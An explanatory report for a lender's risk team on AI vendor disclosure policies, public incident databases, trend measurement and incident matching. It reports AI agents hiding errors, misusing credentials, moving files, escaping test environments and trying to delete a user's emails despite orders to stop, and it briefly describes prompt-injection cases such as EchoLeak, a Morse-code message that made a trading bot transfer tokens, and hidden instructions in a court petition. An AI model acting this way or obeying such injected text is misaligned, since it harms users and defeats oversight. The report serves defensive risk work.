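Most flaws reach the public record because an outsider reported them, so it matters which reports suppliers accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied this in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, using 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each vendor's disclosure policy, its rules for outsiders reporting a flaw, and found 168 policies or security contacts. They then analysed in detail the 48 that mention AI.

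Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and only 18% mentioned AI problems. Among companies selling data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. A vendor may still fix AI flaws if its policy doesn't mention them. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, does not mention AI, but the company patched a flaw that let attackers run code through its agent by prompt injection.

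The policies that do mention AI are much more welcoming to some problems than to others:

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept problems that resemble ordinary security flaws or threaten their own intellectual property, and they mostly refuse reports that a model produced something false. This pattern is fairly clear, though the numbers are small. Eight vendors gave lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for an exclusion, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said it could not be reproduced reliably. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a full fix may be infeasible. The first reason is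 sound for a chatbot that only produces text, but weaker for the lender's agent, because a borrower's own session can end in a refund.

Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. Of the 1,130 incidents recorded up to December 2024, they could link 320 to 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these, but just 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems.

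That mismatch is probably real but overstated, because the incident database depends heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot's racist answer than a security flaw that a supplier fixed quietly. A programme that pays researchers for bugs also may not be the right place for complaints about discrimination. The study argues only that vendors should at least track such problems through other channels, not that they should put them in scope.

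The sample also leans towards well-known companies. The study's preliminary look at smaller vendors suggests they have not begun to address AI in their policies. The companies behind the lender's scoring model and ranking tool could well be among them, so the lender should ask each one where to report unfair treatment of a group by its tool.

### What model developers publish about themselves

The large developers publish reports about people who misuse their models, such as Anthropic's analysis of banned accounts and OpenAI's reports on malicious use. Piao and colleagues welcome OpenAI's reports but want developers to share data that outsiders can study. For the lender, these reports mainly concern forged payslips and cloned voices, so they should go to the fraud team. A developer can describe only the misuse it noticed on its own service, so its reports would not cover a gang that runs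 a downloaded model on its own computers.

Developers publish system cards with new models to describe how they tested the models and what went wrong. These cards contain more about misbehaving agents than most buyers would expect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, collects 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of the incidents happened in real use. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

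METR included only incidents described in enough detail, so the count partly reflects who wrote more down and doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. Even for the incidents it included, METR often had very limited information for grading.

Incident disclosures are newer, and OpenAI's began after outsiders exposed an incident. On 4 September 2026 outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that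 departs from what developers intended.

Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more cases on 16 September, along with a new internal process for reporting them. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the cases involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, and that the behaviour included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online. In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

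Agents have concealed errors, so the lender should confirm refunds from its payment records rather than from the agent's own summary. Agents have also misused credentials, so the lender should give its agent access only to the account of the borrower in the conversation. The lender can't use these incidents to estimate a failure rate for a customer service agent, which does very different work from an unreleased model under test.

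Developers have reasons to publish less than they know. Participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought that AI flaws attract unusual attention, which discourages companies from disclosing them and perhaps even from looking for them. A supplier with a long list of incidents may therefore have a worse product or may search harder, and a buyer usually can't tell which. Independent checking would help. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that US agencies recommended outside auditors in October, after several developers reported that models had escaped from test environments.

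### Notices to ask for in a contract

A contract can require some of what suppliers don't publish. The lender should ask each AI supplier to notify a named person about:

- **Security flaws on the supplier's servers** that exposed the lender's data or let an outsider control the product, within 72 hours of confirmation, whether or not a CVE number exists.
- **Changes to the model**, including retraining, before they take effect. The scoring company retrains twice a year, and each new version could treat some applicants differently.
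- **Components**, meaning the models and frameworks inside the product, and any replacement of them. Piao and colleagues similarly urge application vendors either to name the AI services they depend on or to forward reports to those suppliers.
- **Wrong or unequal results** that the supplier's own tests or another customer found, with the test method and the figures.
- **Agent misbehaviour** in real use by the same model, if it involved permissions that the lender's agent also has.
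- **Legal trouble**, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry about the product.

For the ranking tool, the notice about unequal results is the most valuable because the lender's threat model rates their likelihood as "Unknown" and lists no controls for them. The supplier may resist providing this notice, since a written test result could later be used as evidence against it.

The lender has more bargaining power with the personnel software company than with the large developer whose model it rents, and that developer probably offers standard terms. If the developer won't promise notice of model changes, the lender can run a fixed set of test conversations through the agent every week and check for changed answers.

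## Public incident databases: how entries are made

Few AI suppliers accept reports of discrimination or false output, so people harmed by an AI system are more likely to go to a journalist, a court or a regulator. Public incident databases collect the resulting articles and documents. The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on human editors who follow the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The main principle is to record public allegations of harm or near harm without ruling on whether each one is true.

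### From a news article to an entry

On 2 September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. They allege that the group used voice-cloning technology to defraud more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about $28 million. By mid-November the AI Incident Database had filed a news agency's article on the case under Incident 1824 and listed it among the latest reports on its front page.

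Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database (AIID) by entering its web address, title, author, publication date and full text. AIID keeps the text as published, apart from menus and advertisements, and calls the stored article a report. The editors write a separate entry about the event, which AIID calls an incident ID.

Before creating one, an editor asks five questions. The answers for the Taipei case would be roughly these:

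| Question | Taipei case |
|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes. One group ran one operation, which can count as a single incident |
| Can the editor identify an AI system? | Yes. The product is unknown, but the kind of technology is enough |
| Did the AI help cause the harm? | Prosecutors allege that it did |
| Did anyone suffer harm, or nearly? | Yes, more than 20,000 people lost money |
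| Is the evidence adequate? | Yes, a prosecutors' statement reported by a news agency |

The third answer is the weakest. Atherton and McGregor's test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, and criminals ran romance scams long before they could clone voices. The entry is good evidence of what the prosecutors allege, but much weaker evidence that the fraud depended on AI.

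The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the system's developer, its deployer, the people harmed and the technology. The title of Incident 1824 includes "Allegedly", as the guide requires for a case no court has decided. It also uses "voice-changing" where the article's headline uses "voice-cloning", probably because editors may use "voice cloning" only when a source establishes that someone imitated a particular voice.

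In AIID, the deployer is whoever used the system, including criminals. If the lender searched the deployer field only for banks, it would find harm that banks caused with AI but miss fraud against them.

Editors prefer to date an incident by the day the harm happened, or by the first known event in a series. The Taipei group began making dating profiles in 2022, so under the guide the incident date should fall in that year. A search for incidents dated autumn 2026 might therefore miss an entry that AIID added that autumn.

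### What the editors leave out

In the lender's own threat model, forged payslips qualify as incidents fairly easily, since a scam can count as soon as someone uses the fake material on a target, even if no money changes hands. A false answer about a debt normally qualifies only if a borrower relied on it and was harmed as a result.

The ranking tool's case would count as an incident once a source identified a person or group the tool had ranked low or screened out. A study that found only a statistical gap between older and younger applicants would be entered as an "issue", AIID's term for a harm that has not yet happened or come to light. Unexploited security flaws are also issues. A search limited to incidents would therefore miss some of the best evidence on bias.

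The rule on near harm matters most for the refund line. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a customer's transfer after a voice-cloning call. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count. If the lender's alarm on the daily refund total stopped an attack, an editor would probably treat the alarm as a built-in safeguard and leave the event out. AIID therefore has little about attacks that controls defeated, which makes it less useful for choosing controls.

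The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under what it calls "a growing rule set", so some older entries might not meet the current rules.

### Several reports, one incident

Editors attach later articles about the same event, and any lawsuit, fine or apology that follows, to the existing ID instead of creating a new incident. The number of incidents therefore stays well below the number of reports.

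One early entry concerns an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the entry with two of its reports. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, one of them in critical condition. According to the other, 24 workers were sent to hospital. The editors' description mentions only the 24, so an analyst who read only that would not know that more than twice as many people needed treatment. The first article also attributes the accident to "an automated machine", which leaves open whether AI was involved.

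Editors can record a separate event as a "variant" of the first incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If a second employer faced a claim over the same ranking tool, an editor might well record it as a variant. The lender should therefore check an incident's variants as well as its reports.

Editors match reports to incidents by hand, and Russo and colleagues tested whether software could help. They took a copy of AIID from October 2024, with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, and trained several small language models to measure how similar two texts are. They then ranked the existing incidents by similarity to each test report. With the best model, the right incident was among the top three for 98% of reports. The figure was 77% when they used only titles, and 58% with a standard keyword method.

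The 98% is impressive, but every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database. The study therefore covers the easier part of the job and does not show how well the program would recognise a new event. Russo and colleagues had also not yet tried it in AIID's workflow. A risk team could still use the same method on its own log to avoid reviewing one event three times because three newspapers covered it.

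### The OECD monitor and two other collections

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses news articles from Event Registry, a commercial service. Software groups articles about the same event and classifies each event as an incident, a hazard, complementary information, a beneficial use or unrelated.

The OECD monitor's published reasons for its classifications are also machine-written. In one case, about funding for AI-enabled weapons, the stated reason for classifying the event as a hazard rather than an incident was that it could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. Readers can at least check this reasoning against the source article.

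| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Events with alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could | AIID's incidents |
| Where the material comes from | News, court filings, official notices and other documents that people submit | News articles | AIID's reports |
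| Size | Numbers up to 1828, mid-November 2026 | About 19,051 incidents and hazards, mid-November 2026 | 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, March 2026 |

The OECD total is about ten times AIID's, mostly because the two projects count different things. In September 2026, the OECD list of incidents and hazards included a warning from China's minister of state security about AI and national security, and an item about AI agents that developed opaque communication in a simulation. AIID's editors would normally reject both, the first because it is a general warning and the second because it happened only in a test.

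The OECD total can also fall. It was about 17,629 when the newest item was dated 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September, perhaps because the software had merged or reclassified some events. By mid-November it had risen to 19,051. Even measured from the higher September figure, the monitor was gaining about 160 entries a week, slightly more than AIID added in May, June and July combined.

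The monitor helps the lender notice news stories early, but somebody then has to read the articles. It will not include cases recorded only in court files. The OECD also asks readers not to present the monitor's contents as official OECD views.

As its name suggests, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) has a wider scope than AIID, and it might include a dispute over a simple automated rule even if no AI were involved. In March 2024, Dixon and Frase, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, identified five databases: AIAAIC, AIID, the OECD monitor, the AI Vulnerability Database and the AI Litigation Database. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* describes such databases as relying mainly on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations.

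The tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) processes AIID's reports, so it is not an independent source. If AIID and the tracker both list an event, the lender has only one piece of evidence.

### What a recent batch contains

AIID publishes a summary of its new entries every three months. From May to July 2026 it added 148 incident IDs, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted into ten groups:

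| Group | New IDs | One example, as reported or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | Deepfakes helped fraudsters change the phone number linked to a man's Indian identity record |
| Influence operations | 25 | TikTok videos imitated television news on Kosovo's election |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | A KPMG report cited sources that did not exist |
| Vehicles, robots and physical safety | 18 | A Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance |
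| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | A man blackmailed a relative with fabricated content |
| Privacy, reputation and other fake media | 12 | An AI-generated poster announced the death of a living actor |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | ChatGPT discouraged a man from seeking medical care |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | An agent tried to delete a user's emails despite orders to stop |
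| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 | Failed face checks disrupted welfare payments in South Africa |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants |

This table has five times as many entries on influence operations as on problems with hiring and pricing. Atherton warns against treating that as a measure of how common they are, because the groups partly reflect what he and others happened to research. Reports of fake media around Kosovo's election led him to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 entries on influence operations concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people.

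The previous batch had a similar run of fake endorsements from the same region. Its summary in the AI Incident Database describes cases from Albania, Kosovo and Croatia, one of which dates back to 2023. Such research is valuable because it preserves cases that the international press missed, but it makes the totals useless as a ranking of risks.

Many of the "new" incidents are also old. Only 56 of the 148 are dated from May to July 2026. The two earliest are dated 1 January 2020, probably because the editors knew the year but not the day.

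For the lender, a few individual entries are worth more than all the totals. Three come close to a yes on its first question, the one about text that makes a customer service agent move money:

- In Incident 1556, someone reportedly used a message in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. Text made an agent move money, but the agent was not doing customer service.
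- In Incident 1510, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts. This was a customer service system, but it gave away accounts and not money.
- In Incident 1497, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. This is the same method as white text on a bank statement.

None of these three shows the whole attack that worries the lender, but each part of it has reportedly occurred in real use. The July ATLAS file still labelled indirect prompt injection only "Demonstrated", but if the Brazilian report is accurate, somebody had already tried it in a real court case in May. The head of customer service should probably hear about all three before the next quarterly decision on refunds.

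Intake has grown since. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 108 new IDs for the three months to January. In the three and a half months after the July batch, the numbering advanced by 210. Atherton had held over several late-July incidents involving agents for the August to October summary, which came out on 6 November.

### How far to trust the fields

Some of the uncertainty in an entry comes from the underlying reports, and editors cannot remove it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents and two classification schemes that others had applied to them. They found unavoidable uncertainty about what caused an incident, how far the harm spread, how severe it was and how the system worked technically. These are the facts a risk team most wants. The reason for this finding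 has not changed since 2024, as a journalist writing about a refused loan still seldom gets to examine the model.

Classification comes after the basic entry and is optional. CSET's scheme describes the harm, the parties and the circumstances. Two people classify each incident independently and others review their work, but the AI Incident Database's page about the scheme, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, states that "mistakes do happen". The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme links what a system was for to the technology it used and the likely cause of failure, and lets the person classifying the incident record how confident they are.

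Missing classifications are a bigger problem than wrong ones. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the core fields and that the optional ones are filled in inconsistently. If the lender filtered by sector for "finance", it would see only the finance cases that someone had classified, and might wrongly conclude from the short list that there are few incidents in finance.

Krawczyk and colleagues count the implicated system among the core fields filled in for nearly all records. The editors, Atherton and McGregor, are less confident. They list sparse tagging of systems as something to audit, and they don't require anyone to add missing tags when editing an old entry. Their account is probably the better guide for older incidents, since they know the backlog.

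| Field | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|
| Incident number and attached reports | Fully, for finding and citing the entry. Decisions should rest on the reports themselves |
| Title and description | Good for a first look. "Allegedly" and "reportedly" are there for a reason |
| Deployer and people harmed | Nearly always present, but only as the sources describe them |
| Developer | Useful when present. Editors do not guess, so a supplier's name may be missing |
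| Implicated system | Reasonable for new entries, patchy for old ones |
| Incident date | Check it against the reports, since it may be the date of a lawsuit or an article |
| Harm type, cause and severity | Too often empty to use as a filter |

### Subscribing, searching and downloading

Anyone with a free AI Incident Database account can subscribe to notifications of new incidents. The database also has a mailing list, but it carries only announcements of major updates, according to the *Contact and Follow* page.

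AIID's numbered list of incidents is probably the best place for a regular check. An analyst can note the last number the team reviewed and read every title after it. At the recent rate, this is about 60 titles a month and takes less than half an hour. Reading by number also catches old events that AIID recently added, which a search by incident date would miss.

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists several other views. One lets the analyst search the full text of reports, which is safer than filtering by category. Another shows submissions that editors have not yet reviewed, which appear sooner but have had less checking. A third lists reports that may have problems, which the analyst should check before passing a report to anyone who will act on it.

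AIID also has a page for each developer, deployer and harmed group. The lender should look up its scoring company, the personnel software company and the developer whose model it rents. These pages also list "related entities", which mostly means that two names appear in the same incident. A bank listed as related to the scoring company is therefore not necessarily its customer.

For larger searches, the lender can download the complete database. The copy starts going out of date immediately, and a company's totals can change when editors merge duplicate names, even without new incidents. Atherton and McGregor advise recording the date of the copy and checking any important finding against the live site.

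The OECD monitor has several filters, including industry, type of harm and business function. The lender could start by filtering for financial services and for hiring, and check the results weekly. Because software assigns these labels, the lender should also search for its suppliers' names.

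## What incident records can show about trends and about one's own systems

Risk teams usually use incident records to find out whether a kind of harm is growing and whether a failure elsewhere could also occur in their own systems. Public databases can help with both questions, but the number of entries is not a reliable measure of growth, and searching for a supplier's name is a poor way to find relevant cases.

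### Why incidents can double while the risk falls

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use the systems in question, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm someone reports. Exposure is the opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations a chatbot has. These invented figures for customer service agents at US lenders show how the count can mislead:

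| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 30 million |
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful conversations per million | 100 | 67 |
| Share that reaches the database | 2% | 2% |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 40 |

Recorded incidents doubled, although each conversation became a third less likely to cause harm. Someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell whether this is what happened. If greater interest from journalists had raised the recorded share to 4% in year 2, the same 40 incidents would mean only 1,000 harmful conversations, and the rate of harm per conversation would have fallen by two-thirds.

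*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses crash reports that operators of self-driving cars in the US must file with the federal road safety regulator. Crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but the rate would still have fallen unless the true figure was below about 108 million.

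People often interpret incident trends without accounting for growth in use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, cites yearly totals of 149, 233 and 362 incidents for 2023 to 2025 from Stanford's AI Index and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work. The totals can't support that conclusion without a measure of use. According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT alone grew from 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so use may well have grown faster than incidents.

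Changes in reporting are harder to correct for because they can raise or lower the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention to AI leads to more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that underreporting has a much stronger effect, but presents this only as a suspicion.

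Reports also arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in AIID. A few very late reports may have raised that mean, but a database will nearly always undercount incidents from the most recent months. The lender should probably leave the last six months out of any comparison. Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves out three months, which may be too few.

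It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If a ranking tool treats applicants unfairly at 50 employers, that could be one incident or 50. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the unsettled questions.

Weighting incidents by severity doesn't make the trend reliable, because people disagree about severity too. In a pilot study described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten AIID incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Incomplete incident reports were one likely reason. Ten incidents is a small sample, but a chart of "severe incidents by year" would need much better agreement than 0.31.

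### A framework for judging trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to make trend claims that takes exposure into account. It starts with a monitoring question in four parts, abbreviated to SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm, defined so that an analyst can count it.
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation.

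The parts fit into one sentence: among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]? The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the figure, as with crash filings |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | Surveys, company statements and other proxies together support an estimate |
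| 3 | Expert judgement | No public figures support even a rough estimate, but experts can give a plausible range |
| 4 | Abstain | The range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

Incident databases give only a lower bound on harm, since the true total can't be less than what people have recorded. When a result combines two estimates, confidence in it is only as high as confidence in the weaker one.

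Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period, and the direction of the two trends determines the category:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The category describes only the direction of change. Total harm can be large and growing in a "Mitigating" case if use grows faster than the rate falls. "Concentrating" means that fewer people are exposed, but those who are exposed fare worse. A "Concentrating" case with a high level of harm may deserve more attention than an "Escalating" case with a low one.

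Weak estimates could easily put a question in the wrong box, so the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 4 million means that the true value probably (with 95% probability) lies between 2 million and 8 million. A program then draws many random values for harm (H) and exposure (E) in both periods and calculates two changes for each draw:

- change in exposure = ln(E₂/E₁)
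- change in harm per exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

If either change is within 0.05 of zero (roughly 5%), the program treats it as flat and marks that draw "Unclassifiable". It shifts more weight to "Unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about direction. The program then outputs a percentage for each category, but these look more exact than they are because the analyst chose the uncertainty factors by judgement.

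Comparing two periods can work even when a source is too incomplete to estimate a total. If it misses 98% of cases in both years, the ratio between the years is still right. But the ratio will be wrong if the share it misses changes, for example after a famous lawsuit.

### The case study on chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns the number of conversations per year in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

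The databases were nearly useless for counting. A language model searching AIID found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations behind these incidents rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries covered whole populations of users or chatbots. The OECD monitor had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

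Mengesha and colleagues therefore built tier 2 estimates, mostly from OpenAI's figures. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to the estimated number of weekly US users of all chatbots, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They also estimated from OpenAI's published test results that the default model responded badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

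| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | about 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | about 1.7 times |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | nearly halved |

The result is Mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. The uncertainty factors were 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure.

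A fall in the harmful share is plausible, but the estimate depends almost entirely on one company's figures. Harm in this calculation is exposure multiplied by the rate of bad responses, so the whole fall comes from the improvement OpenAI reported in its own models. The fall was smaller if other chatbots, whose share of use was growing at the time, improved less. The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured bad responses on "challenging" conversations and the estimate applies that rate to all conversations. Teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases, may have had a different experience from the average user.

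Even so, the exercise gets further than the raw counts, which would have suggested that chatbots were becoming rapidly more dangerous.

### A monitoring question for the lender's agent

The third line of the lender's threat model is an agent that gives a borrower wrong information about a debt. A monitoring question for it could be:

*Among conversations between borrowers and the service agent in which the borrower asks about an amount, a due date or a fee, in how many does the agent contradict the account record, per quarter?*

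The lender is much better placed than an outside researcher because it can measure the exposure directly from its own chat logs. It can estimate the harm from the chats its staff already read, which number 200 a week. If staff picked only chats of this kind, they would read 2,600 of them a quarter.

Suppose they find 13 wrong answers in a quarter with 60,000 such chats, and 10 in the next quarter, with 120,000. The estimated total rises from 300 to about 460, while the rate falls from 0.5% to just under 0.4%. But 13 and 10 could easily differ by chance, so the lender should record the trend as unclassifiable, even though a rising total and a falling rate would count as Mitigating on the grid. To detect a fall of that size reliably, staff would have to read roughly 50,000 chats a quarter. The lender would do better to write a program that compares the amounts and dates in the agent's answers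 with the account record, and have staff check what it flags.

A similar question about refund fraud across all lenders would probably end in tier 4. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and companies seldom report the ones that fail, so outsiders can't estimate the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. In their data, which came from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between two years, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflected which organisations had contributed data, and the researchers left the question unclassified, as they did with one about deepfake investment scams.

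For refunds, then, the lender should keep asking only whether the attack has happened outside a test. One well-documented case can answer that without a denominator.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that writing and answering a monitoring question takes one to two hours. That seems reasonable for the two or three harms that matter most to the lender, but too much for every line of the threat model.

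### Matching incidents by intended use

The lender can't reliably identify which incidents could happen in its own systems by searching for the names of its suppliers and models. Kornilova and colleagues explain why such a search returns irrelevant incidents and misses relevant ones. A widely used model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications. If the lender searched for the developer of its rented language model, it might find invented legal citations, dangerous medical advice and fake celebrity videos, few of which bear on questions about a loan account. The same search would miss incidents involving a closely similar product built on another company's model. For example, the complaint that Eightfold's tools secretly scored job applicants matters to the lender's ranking tool even if the lender has never bought anything from Eightfold.

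Comparing intended uses is better, but the documents make this difficult. An incident report describes what went wrong and often barely mentions what the system was for. An inventory entry does give the purpose, but among details of data handling and approvals that have nothing to do with the comparison. The method that Kornilova and colleagues described in August 2026 rewrites both before comparing them:

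1. For each incident, a language model writes a plausible statement of the system's purpose, as someone might have written it before the system went into use.
2. For each inventory entry, a language model writes a similar statement, leaving out everything except intended use.
3. Another program turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
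4. The program ranks the incidents by how similar their embeddings are to that of the inventory entry.

For the ranking tool, the inventory statement might be "Orders job applications so that recruiters read the most suitable first". The statement for the Eightfold incident might be "Scores candidates to help employers decide whom to consider". The two statements share hardly any words, so a keyword search could miss the match, but their embeddings should be close. The lender also needs to disclose only one sentence about the tool's purpose.

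The method comes from Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors AIID. Kornilova works there, although this was not a paid post. The post gives no accuracy figures, so a buyer can't tell how many relevant incidents the method misses. The language model may also misstate an incident's purpose, which will make the ranking wrong even if the embeddings are good.

Two studies of related methods are encouraging, but neither fills that gap. Russo and colleagues' 98% success rate was for linking a news report to its own incident, which is much easier than finding a different event with a similar purpose. They also warn that comparing texts may overlook causes the text doesn't mention. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) addresses a problem closer to the lender's. Its program compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents on eight features, such as field of use, type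 of user and kind of output, and on text similarity. A language model used as a judge rated its suggestions above those of a generic method in 86.2% of comparisons.

After a study with 21 users, Tang and colleagues added 13 more features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and legal jurisdiction, and the preference rate rose to 91.4%. This rate doesn't show how many of the suggested incidents were relevant. A language model had also rated the program's training examples, so the judge and the program may miss the same things.

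The lender can run its own test with little effort. An analyst picks 20 incidents that the team has already judged relevant to one of its three systems, runs the matching, and counts how many rank in the top ten for the right system. If only half do, the team should keep reading the titles of new incidents in addition to using the matching.

Matching by use may also miss attacks that matter for the service agent. Kornilova and colleagues designed it for incidents that are not security problems. Of the three AIID entries closest to the lender's refund question, one involved a trading bot and another a tool in a Brazilian labour court. Neither system's purpose resembles answering borrowers' questions, so both entries would probably rank low, even though the method of attack could work on the lender's agent. For attacks, comparing what the agent reads and what it can do makes more sense. The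 inventory therefore needs one search by purpose, for errors and unfair treatment, and another by inputs and permitted actions, for attacks.

### What public records leave out about causes

A matching incident record shows that a similar system failed. To decide whether its own system would fail, the lender needs to know why the other one did, and public records seldom contain enough detail to determine that.

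*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the available tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are observable faults in how the agent handles that information, such as overlooking part of a request; the term does not imply a human-like mind.

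Suppose another lender reports that hidden text in a bank statement triggered a refund. Perhaps its software did not filter uploaded documents (a system factor), the agent had a refund tool it did not need (a contextual factor), or the model followed the hidden text as an instruction (a cognitive error). All three may be true. The lender would address the first with a better filter, the second with narrower permissions and the third with a different model.

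EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot, shows how little the public learns even about a well-documented case. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number. The public advisories explain what could happen, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from them how Copilot's defences worked or exactly why it complied. They list three kinds of information that an investigator would need, each of which would help the lender with a different decision:

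| Missing information | What the lender could judge with it |
|---|---|
| Activity logs: what the agent read, wrote and did | Whether its own document filter would have caught the text |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the other agent could do things its own cannot |
| System design and record of changes | Whether an update caused the failure, and whether the fix would work elsewhere |

AIID, the AI Vulnerability Database and the OECD monitor generally lack all three because they depend on published or volunteered material. Companies have reasons to withhold this information, since logs contain personal data and design documents contain trade secrets. Incident categories don't replace the missing details. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and one after it misread a stop sign. A typical classification could assign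 both the same type of harm and the same technical cause, although an engineer would fix them differently.

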